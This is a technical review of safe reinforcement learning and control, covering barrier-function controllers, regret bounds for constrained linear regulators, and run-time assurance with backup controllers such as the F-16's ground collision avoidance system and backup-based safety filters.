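The guarantee does not cover input limits. The paper proves that the input stays bounded, but the bound depends on the slope of B, the drift and the weights, and it may be far larger than the torque the motor can produce.

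### Stretching the coordinates

An older route removes the constraint by changing variables. For a variable x between −1 and 1, for example, designers can define

s = ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)),

which runs from minus infinity to infinity as x crosses its allowed range. An ordinary actor-critic learner then regulates s. If s stays finite, x stays within its limits, so any proof that the learner keeps s bounded is also a proof of safety. There is no multiplier to estimate.

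The method stretches each variable separately, so it handles only box constraints. It cannot keep a vehicle away from a round obstacle in the middle of the floor, or express the cart's stopping condition, in which the allowed position depends on the speed.

Stretching does not make the actuator any stronger either. The speed of s is 2/(1 − x²) times the speed of x, and if the actuator cannot stop x before the limit, s reaches infinity in finite time. The transformation therefore replaces the question of whether a safe input exists with whether a controller can stabilise the stretched system. A controller with limited inputs may be unable to do so from some states in the box.

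*Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States*, by Satharasi and colleagues, reports that later versions of the method relax the persistent excitation requirement and handle unknown constants in the model. The version by Mahmud and colleagues does the latter, but its designers must know the functions that multiply those constants, and its stability proof still relies on a fallback controller at the start.

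### A safeguarding term with constant gain

Cohen and Belta (2023) keep the original coordinates and handle performance and safety separately. A model-based learner produces the performance policy, and a "safeguarding controller" adds a term along the gradient of a barrier Lyapunov function. Designers set the term's constant gain to balance safety against stability. The ACIL paper describes its method as similar in spirit, with an estimated multiplier in place of the gain.

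The designers have to supply the barrier function B and know how the input affects it. At states where the input cannot change B, Cohen and Belta can rely on the condition that the uncontrolled system does not increase B. This condition is weaker than gᵀ∇B ≠ 0 and suits machines with fewer inputs than states.

Satharasi and colleagues object that the stability proof requires a bound on the slope of the barrier function. This bound may be hard to obtain near the edge of the safe set, where the slope grows without limit. As the slope grows, the safeguarding term can also exceed what any real actuator can deliver. A successor by Cohen and colleagues (2023) does not need the bound because it uses barrier functions that fall to zero at the edge. Satharasi and colleagues think both controllers perform well but are not optimal, since neither includes the safety term in the cost that the learner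 minimises.

The successor also solves a small optimisation problem at every step to make the learned command safe. According to Satharasi and colleagues, this can remove the stability the learned policy would have alone, and filters of this type can create new rest points. For example, a vehicle might stop permanently behind an obstacle because every command towards the goal is unsafe and the filter always returns the nearest safe one.

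### Safety as an extra state variable

Satharasi and colleagues build on the barrier states of Almubarak and colleagues. The designers describe the safe set by a function h that is positive inside and zero on the edge. They then form a barrier such as β = K/h, which goes to infinity at the edge, and define a new variable

z = β(x) − β(0).

The variable z is zero at the rest point, and the system is safe exactly as long as z remains finite. The learner treats z as an extra state variable with its own equation of motion, and the running cost penalises z² along with the ordinary state and the input. Since h can describe almost any smooth shape, the method is not restricted to box constraints.

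Along a real trajectory, x determines z, so the method amounts to adding (β(x) − β(0))² to the running cost and has the same drawback as that approach. Satharasi and colleagues also assume that the optimal cost V* has a continuous gradient over the whole augmented space. An obstacle can easily violate this assumption. If passing it on the left and on the right has the same cost from some state, the best direction jumps there, and the gradient of V* is discontinuous.

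Satharasi and colleagues also assume, implicitly as they acknowledge, that some controller can stabilise the augmented system. With the equations as printed, this is impossible for part of the space. The clearance implied by z changes at exactly the same rate as the true clearance h(x), so if the two differ, no input can make them equal. On the real machine they agree from the start. But the optimal cost should exist for every pair (x, z), and from a mismatched pair z never returns to zero, so the cost is infinite. Satharasi and colleagues point to a compensation technique for systems that are not stabilisable, which appears to be necessary here.

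### Learning the constants and learning the push

The designers first need h, g, the known part of the drift, the functions that multiply the unknown constants, and a bound on the size of those constants. To find the constants, the algorithm compares the current state with the state a fixed time T ago. The change equals the integral of the known terms plus the integral of Y(x) times the unknown constants, which gives a linear equation for the constants without measuring accelerations. The algorithm stores a set of these equations and replaces an old one only when a new one makes the set more informative. The machine therefore has to move enough for a limited period, after which the estimates converge exponentially.

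Safety depends more on the learned policy in the barrier-state controller than in ACIL. ACIL's barrier term has a guaranteed minimum strength, whatever the weights. In the barrier-state controller, the whole command, including the reaction to z, depends on the actor's weights. If these weights are badly wrong, the command may push the system towards the obstacle.

The safety theorem holds only if the state, the errors in the constants and the errors in the actor's and critic's weights are jointly small enough at the start. Satharasi and colleagues do not explicitly require a stabilising initial policy, but this condition comes close to requiring one, because the initial actor must already be near the optimal one. Engineers cannot verify the condition directly because they do not know the optimal weights.

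The theory minimises the cost over all real values of the input u, and the effect of u on z grows steeply near the edge.

### An obstacle in the plane

The simulation in *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* has two state variables and one input, which directly affects only the second. ACIL's eigenvalue condition fails for such a system. The state starts at (2.5, 4) and must reach the origin while avoiding a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (1, 2). Four constants in the drift are unknown, and their estimates start at zero.

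Satharasi and colleagues compare three learners: their own, the successor to Cohen and Belta's controller, and one with no safety constraint. Their controller avoids the disc-shaped obstacle, and the errors in its four constants fall to zero. The successor stays farther from the obstacle. They conclude that barrier states improve efficiency, stability and learning, but they present paths and parameter errors without accumulated costs. Passing closer may lower the accumulated cost, but it also leaves less room for a disturbance that the model omits.

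The clearance also depends on the setting K. With K = 0.01, the penalty z² is about 0.008 at a distance of 0.1 from the disc and about 1 at 0.01, while the ordinary state penalty near the disc is about 5. The z² penalty therefore does almost nothing to encourage a margin until the state is very close to the disc. A larger K would make it take effect farther away.

Another reason for caution is that the paper's equation for z uses the wrong slope for K/h. The slope is −K/h², or −β²/K in terms of β, but the paper gives −K/β². This may be only a misprint. If the simulation used the printed expression, z changed most slowly near the obstacle, where it should change fastest.

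### When safety and stability conflict

*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* treats safety and stability as two sets of constraints on a neural-network policy, whereas the controllers described so far combine safety and performance in one formula for the command. The safety constraints limit how fast a barrier function may fall, and the stability constraint requires a measure of distance from the target to shrink.

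Safety and stability conditions can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a controller sets the velocity of a robot on a track. The robot is at 3.9 metres, its target is at 10 metres, and the stretch from 4 to 6 metres is forbidden. A typical safety condition lets the gap between the robot and the forbidden stretch shrink at a rate of at most its current size per second. The gap is 0.1 metres, so the robot can move forward at no more than 0.1 m/s. A typical stability condition requires the squared distance to the target to fall at a rate of at least half its current value per second, which takes at least about 1.5 m/s, so no velocity meets both conditions.

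The learner does not see this conflict as a contradiction, because it handles constraints through penalties. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method. For a constraint c ≤ 0, the violation is r = max(0, c), and in its basic form the method minimises

J + λr + ½ρr²,

where J is the ordinary training objective and ρ is a positive weight. After each round it raises λ by ρr, so a persistent violation becomes steadily more expensive. The barrier-Lyapunov paper chose this over the more common primal-dual method, in which engineers have to tune separate learning rates for the networks and the multipliers. The underlying learner is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that here trains one policy network and two networks that estimate the long-run value of actions.

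The algorithm builds its constraints from data collected during learning, so it reduces violations at sampled states over many updates, and a policy partway through training can still break the limits. ACIL's proof shows that, if its assumptions hold, the state stays within the limits throughout training.

If two constraints conflict, r cannot reach zero for both, and the multipliers keep rising without producing a safe command. The best compromise between the constraints depends on their units. In the track example, with equal weights on the two squared violations, it is still about 1.5 m/s, because the stability condition involves larger numbers. At that speed, the robot would enter the forbidden stretch in less than a tenth of a second.

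The paper's backup controller takes over in such a conflict. It keeps the barrier conditions as hard constraints but makes stability only a term in its objective function. On the track, it would hold the robot to 0.1 m/s or less and stop it before the 4-metre mark, so the robot would be safe but would never reach its target. On an open floor, the robot could go round the obstacle, but only if the engineers' reference signal led it that way.

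The backup resolves conflicts between safety and stability only when the barrier conditions themselves have a solution. If braking is limited, they may not have one, as with the cart at 7 metres.

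## A constrained linear regulator and the price of learning safely

The proofs for nonlinear constrained learners keep the state within its limits but put no figure on the performance lost while learning. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, researchers can bound that loss. The system moves in discrete steps,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where wₜ is a random disturbance, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. This is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). If engineers know A and B and there are no limits, a standard formula gives the best controller, which has the linear form u = Kx. With limits on the state there is no such formula, even for a known system.

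Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, treat the case where A and B are unknown and the limits apply at every step. Their disturbances are Gaussian, so an arbitrarily large one is always possible and no controller can rule out a violation. They therefore use chance constraints,

P(αᵀzₜ ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ for every t,

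where zₜ stacks the state and the input, and α and β describe one limit. With δ = 0.05, the limit must hold with a probability of at least 95 per cent at each step.

### Regret against the best safe linear controller

Regret here is the learner's total cost over T steps minus J*. J* is the lowest expected cost that a stable linear controller designed with knowledge of A and B could achieve over the same steps under the same chance constraints.

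Room heating makes a simple example. Let x be the deviation from the desired temperature in degrees, with

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

a disturbance of variance 1, and a cost of u², so that only energy matters. The deviation must stay below 3 degrees with a probability of 95 per cent. Once the system has settled, x is normally distributed around zero, and the constraint holds exactly when its standard deviation is at most 3/1.645, which means a variance of at most 3.33.

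With the heating and cooling off, the variance is 5.26, which is too high. The controller u = −0.4x reduces it to 1.33 and uses 0.213 units of energy per step. The safe linear controller that uses the least energy is about u = −0.064x. It lets the variance rise to 3.33 and uses only 0.0135 units per step. Keeping the first controller therefore uses about 0.2 more units per step than necessary, which adds up to about 2,000 after 10,000 steps and 200,000 after a million.

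### The learner starts from a safe controller

Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a linear controller that stabilises the system and satisfies every chance constraint with a margin ε. In the heating example, this controller could be u = −0.4x. It keeps the deviation below 1.9 degrees with a probability of 95 per cent, which leaves a margin of 1.1 degrees.

The designers also need to know the covariance of the disturbance, an upper bound on the size of A and B, and how quickly the initial controller damps out a deviation. These figures have to come from tests or a conservative model.

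*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier algorithm that starts from a known set of models containing the true one. The set must be small enough for a single linear controller to stabilise every model in it, and some linear controller must satisfy the constraints with a margin. Li and colleagues say it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to satisfy hard constraints without such prior knowledge.

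In the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, the initial controller is a starting point for exploration and later a reference towards which the algorithm can shift a policy that is too risky. It does not act as a backup controller, because no monitor checks the state and nothing takes over if a large disturbance pushes the state past a limit.

The regulator's task is also easier than a backup controller's, because it only has to keep the system safe during ordinary operation around the rest point. Li and colleagues assume the system starts at or near that point, and they recommend first using another method to bring it back if it is far away.

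### Exploring within the margin

The algorithm begins by adding random inputs of a fixed size c to the initial controller. The margin determines how large c can be. Under u = −0.4x, half of any deviation in the heated room survives to the next step. Random inputs of size 0.5 can therefore shift the temperature by at most

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 degree

from where it would otherwise have been. Since 1.9 + 1 is still less than 3, the constraint holds throughout this phase, whatever the true values of A and B, provided the assumed bounds are correct.

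A small margin makes learning slow. The permitted size of the random inputs is proportional to ε, and the theorem's exploration phase lengthens with 1/c² once the inputs are small. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as much exploration.

### Tightening the limit

After this phase the algorithm has an estimate of the system, but it cannot treat the estimate as exact. Suppose it estimates the coefficient 0.9 as 0.88. The optimal controller among those that appear safe is then u = −0.044x. In the real room, this controller gives a variance of 3.75 instead of 3.33, and the temperature exceeds the limit on 6.1 per cent of steps instead of 5.

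The remedy is constraint tightening, in which the learner plans for a stricter limit than the real one to leave a margin for model error. The table shows how much performance this sacrifices in the heating example when the estimate of 0.9 is correct but the learner must still allow for errors of various sizes.

| Error allowed for | Controller | Actual variance | Energy per step | Excess over the best |
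|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.04 | −0.104x | 2.73 | 0.0294 | 0.0159 |
| ±0.02 | −0.084x | 3.00 | 0.0210 | 0.0075 |
| ±0.01 | −0.074x | 3.15 | 0.0171 | 0.0036 |
| none | −0.064x | 3.33 | 0.0135 | 0 |

Halving the uncertainty roughly halves the excess cost. Without a constraint, it would cut the excess cost by about three quarters, because the cost curve is flat at its minimum and small errors there add little. Here the best controller is at the constraint limit, where the cost curve still slopes, so even a little caution raises the cost roughly in proportion.

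Hutchinson and colleagues do not use an interval like this. They plan in terms of Σ, the covariance matrix of the state and input that a policy should produce, and require

⟨ααᵀ, Σ⟩ + μ⟨V⁻¹, Σ⟩ ≤ ξ.

The first term is the variance of the limited quantity, and the second is the tightening. On the right, ξ is slightly less than β²/Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)², the largest variance that the chance constraint allows, where Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The matrix V starts at λI, a constant λ times the identity matrix, and the algorithm adds zzᵀ for each recorded step, so V⁻¹ shrinks as data accumulate. The tightening includes uncertainty only in the directions in which the policy will move the system, and running the policy supplies data in those directions.

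If V grows in proportion to the number of steps t, the tightening shrinks like μ/t. The algorithm sets μ on the order of √T. Ignoring other constants, in a run of T = 10,000 steps the tightening would be 1 after 100 steps, 0.1 after 1,000 and 0.01 at the end.

### Choosing a policy and scaling it back

To choose a new policy, the algorithm first solves a semidefinite program, a type of matrix optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The program finds the covariance that minimises the control objective while satisfying the limit under at least one model that fits the data. The true system may differ from that model, so the resulting policy is usually too risky to run.

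The algorithm then mixes this optimistic covariance with that of the initial controller, giving the optimistic one the largest share that satisfies the tightened limit. In the heating example, suppose the optimistic variance is 3.33 and the initial controller's is 1.33, and the tightening adds 0.5 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A mixture with 78 per cent of the optimistic covariance then just meets the limit of 3.33. When the tightening falls to a tenth of those values, the share rises to 97.5 per cent.

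Switching abruptly between two safe policies can still break a limit, because the state carries the effects of earlier inputs. Li and colleagues therefore move from one policy to the next in small steps. Hutchinson and colleagues shift the target covariance by a fraction of about 1/√T per step. They solve a new program only when the determinant of V has doubled, so the number of programs grows logarithmically with T.

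### From T²ᐟ³ to √T

In the unconstrained problem, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári obtained the first regret bound of order √T in 2011. Later work showed that no algorithm can do better in general when both matrices are unknown. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) describes exceptions, including problems with one matrix known in advance, where the bound can be of order log² T.

With constraints, Li and colleagues proved a bound of order T²ᐟ³ for a run of T steps. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Exploring for N steps incurs a loss proportional to N and leaves a model error of about 1/√N. Tightening the constraints then adds a loss at each step proportional to that error, or about T/√N over the rest of the run. The two losses balance at N = T²ᐟ³. In a run of a million steps, that means 10,000 steps of exploration and a further loss of about 10,000.

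*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) achieves √T regret for systems with one state and one input. It shows that a constraint that affects the best controller also makes the system easier to learn, while a looser one leaves the problem close to the unconstrained case. Hutchinson and colleagues extended the rate to any number of states and inputs, though under chance constraints. Their learner keeps collecting useful data after the exploration phase, so the tightening keeps shrinking. Summing √T/t over the run gives √T times a logarithm.

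A bound of order √T means that a hundred times more steps give about ten times more total regret, so the average regret per step falls by a factor of ten. The constants in the first two rows of the table are set to one, so only the growth from left to right is meaningful in those rows.

| Regret | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order √T | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Order T²ᐟ³ | 464 | 10,000 | 22 times |
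| Keeping u = −0.4x | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100 times |

The logarithmic factors make the actual growth somewhat faster. The designers must also fix T in advance, because μ, λ and the length of the exploration phase all depend on it. The two columns therefore compare separately planned runs, and the theorem does not guarantee that the loss in a single run follows this curve.

Schiffer and Janson point out that no constrained algorithm can beat √T regret in general, since a problem with very loose limits is the same as one without limits. Safety therefore does not change the regret's growth rate, but it does increase the constant factor, which rises as the initial controller's margin shrinks.

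### How far the result reaches

The constant can be enormous. The theorem's formula for the length of the exploration phase contains the factor

300² · w̄²d² · max(1/σ, m/c²).

In the heating example, the noise terms w̄ and σ are both 1, the number of inputs m is 1, the total number of states and inputs d is 2, and c is 0.5. These values make the factor 1.44 million. The formula multiplies it by λ, which is larger than √T, and by another number above one. Exploration therefore fits into the run only if √T exceeds 1.44 million, which means more than two trillion steps. At one step per minute, that is nearly four million years.

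These settings are impractical because they come from a proof in which Hutchinson and colleagues did not try to keep the constants small. The algorithm might work well with a shorter exploration phase, but the theorem would no longer cover it, and they report no experiments that could show how it behaves.

The chance constraint is also weaker than the limits in the earlier sections. If the heated room must stay within its limit with 95 per cent probability at each step, it may still exceed the limit an average of 50 times in 1,000 steps, by any amount. The designers cannot require a probability of exceeding the limit below about 0.13 per cent, because even a controller that cancelled every deviation at the next step would leave a standard deviation of 1 degree.

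Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee. If disturbances are bounded, then with high probability their algorithm keeps the state within its limits at every step of the run. The newer result has a better rate under a weaker constraint, and it leaves open whether a √T rate is possible under the stronger constraint when the system has several states.

Regret also depends on the comparison controller. Hutchinson et al. and Li et al. measure it against the best safe linear controller. Schiffer and Janson call this a potentially very weak baseline. Their constraint limits the expected next state. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a linear controller that leaves any fraction of a deviation in place will eventually break this limit, so the only safe one cancels the whole deviation at every step. In the heated room, this controller would be u = −0.9x and would use 0.81 units of energy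 per step.

Schiffer and Janson instead compare their learner with truncated linear controllers, which follow a linear law until the expected next state would cross the limit and then apply just enough input to prevent it. Such a controller could leave the heating off most of the time. A learner with low regret against linear controllers may still use far more energy than a truncated linear controller.

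Finally, the proofs require a linear system with fixed A and B, and those of Hutchinson and colleagues also require independent Gaussian disturbances that affect every state variable. A vehicle's dynamics stop being linear when its tyres lose grip under hard braking, which is when the limit matters most.

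## Aircraft that switch to a simpler trusted controller

Backup controllers do not depend on a linear model of the machine, and aircraft in service already use them. The basic pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). The architecture combines an advanced controller chosen for performance, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that switches between them. Aviation engineers use the broader term run-time assurance for any system that checks an unverified controller during operation and overrides it when necessary.

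### Why the advanced controller can stay unverified

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one always works but cannot prove the same of the fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not change its items, then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

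A command to an aircraft is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one, or even a good one. Sha proposes checking the state the command leads to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft from that state, the command is safe to execute.

The decision logic therefore lets a command through only if the predicted next state is in the backup's recoverable set, and otherwise switches to the backup. A system that starts in this set stays there however the nominal controller chooses its commands, whether that controller is a pilot, a random number generator, or a partly trained neural network.

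Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof does not get harder as the nominal controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. This suits a learning controller, whose policy changes with every update.

Engineers still have to verify everything else. According to Sha, faults in the advanced software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The argument also requires an accurate prediction of the next state.

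Sha's example from airline service is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable, so it cannot use its full abilities.

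Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which even the backup can be unverified. The backup computes a recovery trajectory, and a monitor checks that the trajectory stays within the limits and ends in a known invariant set. If the backup later fails to find a new safe trajectory, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the best-documented backup controller in aviation, protects pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014.

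The F-16 version has one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system keeps predicting the path that the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and takes control when that path meets a stored terrain profile plus a safety buffer.

A fixed minimum altitude would be a poor substitute for this prediction. If an aircraft flies at constant speed v in a dive of angle γ and pulls n times the force of gravity, the height it loses before levelling off is

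(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

The table applies this formula to an aircraft at 250 m/s pulling 5 g. It also gives the extra height lost if the aircraft first needs an illustrative two seconds to roll level, and the height it loses in 1.5 seconds of unchanged flight.

| Dive angle | Pull-up | Extra for a two-second roll | 1.5 seconds of the same dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 87 m | 65 m |
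| 30° | 210 m | 250 m | 188 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 433 m | 325 m |

An aircraft that is upside down in a 60-degree dive needs almost 1,200 metres to recover, while one with level wings in a 10-degree dive needs 24. A minimum altitude high enough for the steep dive would make low-level flying impossible.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the roll and pull-up clear the terrain. It excludes states from which only a turn would save the aircraft, for example in front of a steep ridge. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft enlarge the set by choosing among three or more manoeuvres. The Air Force accepted a smaller set with a single manoeuvre because engineers could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from training.

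### Intervening late enough

Pilots would not tolerate a system that took control while they were flying low on purpose. One told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false activation. Hobbs and colleagues rank the requirements as do no harm first, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions, and say this order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

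In 1995, researchers defined interference by having pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The resulting criterion uses "time available", the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. An activation counts as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remain, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The system therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds, which must include any allowance for errors in the terrain map, the navigation or the predicted path. If those errors require a margin of half a second, one second is left. For very low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection but interrupts them less often.

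The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft's course clears the terrain. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, so the safety argument does not cover those conditions.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which is undated, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in 12 incidents since late 2014.

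These saves are strong evidence that a backup can take over a fast, nonlinear machine at the right moment, but they don't support any learning method, because the nominal controller was a human pilot. The standards body ASTM International makes the pilot's role explicit in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), where an appendix on ground collision avoidance classes the pilot as the "unassured function".

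Safety also depends on how often the backup must take over. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98 per cent for Auto GCAS. If this means that 98 of every 100 necessary recoveries succeed, most trained pilots will never experience a failed one, because they need recoveries very rarely. But a learned controller that needed a recovery once every 100 flight hours would crash about once every 5,000 hours. Engineers must show that a commercial aircraft stays safe after any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

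### Learned controllers in flight

The best-known flights with a learned controller come from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programme's agents won all five of their simulated dogfights against human pilots. The agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet.

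In December 2022, the agents began flying the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the learned controller independently. According to an official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, they never had to during the dogfights.

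On the X-62A, the nominal controller was a machine and the backup was a person, the reverse of Auto GCAS. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes this arrangement as the prevailing practice in flight tests of autonomous aircraft. A safety pilot can respond to problems that nobody has written into a monitor, but this does not show that automatic decision logic would catch the same problems.

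The programme also made only 21 test flights. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them, the true intervention rate could still be 13 per cent, since a controller with that rate would complete 21 flights without an intervention about one time in 20. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, so the flights did not all test the same system.

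Nagarajan and colleagues give an example closer to learning on the machine itself. An experimental aircraft, again with a safety pilot as the backup, has flown for two decades with a controller whose neural network learns in flight how the real aircraft differs from the model engineers used to design the controller.

Another design is for an autopilot that keeps learning in service. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an automatic backup takes over, and the pilot can disengage both. What the autopilot would learn from these interventions is a separate problem, because the recorded flight would include commands it did not choose.

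### What ASTM F3269 requires

The ASTM standard F3269 gives manufacturers a way to use functions that they cannot certify by the usual methods. Those methods require evidence that each piece of software and hardware was developed following an accepted process, which manufacturers can rarely produce for a neural network. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard primarily covers unmanned aircraft, but may also apply to parts of crewed ones.

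The standard requires four assured components around the unassured controller. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects dangerous behaviour, one or more recovery functions provide the backup, and a switch passes on exactly one command at a time. The monitor must act at a threshold inside the actual safety bounds, so the recovery function has time to work.

Designers also have to determine the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The assured system may operate only when both sets of conditions are met. For example, if the monitor has terrain data for a whole country but the pull-up works only above a certain speed, the aircraft has no protection below that speed anywhere in the country.

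Most of the verification work therefore moves to the backup and its monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective components need the same assurance level the learned function would otherwise have needed. If that function is critical to flight, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet the highest level. The manufacturer saves work later because it can update the learned function with little or no recertification.

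ASTM says designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Meeting its standard does not amount to certification. When ASTM wrote the standard, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that use run-time assurance.

### Delay, shared faults and repeated switching

The recoverable set is calculated as if the backup acts immediately. In practice, measuring the state, deciding to switch and moving the actuators all take time, and the nominal controller may make the situation worse during the delay. For example, the cart with the 10-metre limit, travelling at 2 m/s with brakes of 0.5 m/s², has to start braking by the 6-metre mark, so the switch must be triggered before then.

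Suppose the switch takes half a second and the learner is accelerating at 0.5 m/s² when the monitor triggers it. The cart travels another 1.06 metres and reaches 2.25 m/s, from which it needs 5.06 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to act by 3.9 metres. In the dive of May 2016, the F-16 was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so it fell about 90 feet during each tenth of a second of delay. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

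A fault that affects both controllers is harder to allow for. The nominal and backup controllers usually move the same control surfaces and may read the same sensors. If the navigation system indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests its hardware and software and stays inactive when it detects a failure. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without a backup. ASTM requires designers to check data for consistency, for instance by comparing independent measurements with a known model of the aircraft's behaviour. An error in that model can still make both the monitor and the backup act incorrectly.

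Repeated switching, or chattering, occurs when the system returns control to the learner too early. A learner that keeps steering towards a limit triggers the backup, which moves the aircraft slightly away from it. The monitor then returns control, the learner steers towards the limit again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. This can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board.

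Designers can keep the backup in control until the system is well inside the safe region, or for a set time, but the learner then loses control for longer than safety requires. A filter that adjusts the command gradually can avoid abrupt switching, but it needs more computation. ASTM recommends that designers prevent chattering and requires them to prevent harmful jumps when one controller replaces another.

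### When the aircraft cannot stop

A backup controller can make a cart safe by stopping it, or a vertical-takeoff drone safe by landing it, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that instead end in a repeating path, such as a circle clear of terrain for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

A backup controller can keep an aircraft's position and speed within limits by flying in a circle, but the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. If the state includes fuel, the circle is no longer an invariant set, and the backup also needs a place to land. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by returning control to a pilot within seconds. A learned controller may repeat the same mistake when it regains control, so its backup has to be able to fly for much longer.

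The German Aerospace Center chose a different outcome for ALAADy, its study of low-altitude cargo delivery. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated place. Nagarajan and colleagues present this as a use of run-time assurance. Ending the flight protects people on the ground but may destroy the aircraft, so engineers could not use this method with passengers on board.

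When an aircraft faces several dangers at once, there may be no single manoeuvre that avoids them all. For example, an aircraft close to both the ground and the edge of its permitted area may have to cross that edge to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. An integrated system can search for one manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

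A backup can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex-style filters as a common way to deploy learned controllers, but says they mainly check for dangers such as collisions. A car that passes every such check may still use up the budget it needs to reach its remaining checkpoints.

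## Three backup-based filters on the same tasks

A backup controller needs a rule for when and how much to intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such rules on the same simulated robots and vehicles, with the same nominal and backup controllers. Model predictive shielding tests one step of the nominal command, then either accepts it or runs the backup. The gatekeeper algorithm searches for the latest moment the backup could still take over. Backup control barrier functions adjust the nominal command and may never run the backup.

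All three filters need a model that predicts the machine's path, a backup controller, and a small invariant set for the backup to reach, such as the cart standing still short of its 10-metre mark. They differ in how much information they require about the nominal controller.

### One step, then the backup

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposes shielding for policies trained in a simulator and then run on a real robot with known equations of motion. At each control step, the shield simulates the nominal command for one step, followed by the backup for up to N steps. If the simulated path stays within the limits and reaches the invariant set, the robot executes the nominal command. Otherwise, it executes the backup's command.

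Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 0.5 m/s², and the learner wants to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. This would carry the cart 0.2025 metres and raise its speed to 2.05 m/s, from which it needs 2.05²/(2 × 0.5) = 4.2025 metres to stop. From 5.5 metres, the predicted stopping point is

5.5 + 0.2025 + 4.2025 = 9.905 metres,

and the shield accepts the step. From 5.7 metres, the predicted stop is 10.105 metres, so the cart brakes at once and would stop at 9.7. The test depends on the command as well as the state. If the learner had asked to coast from 5.7 metres, the predicted stop would have been 9.9 metres and the shield would have accepted.

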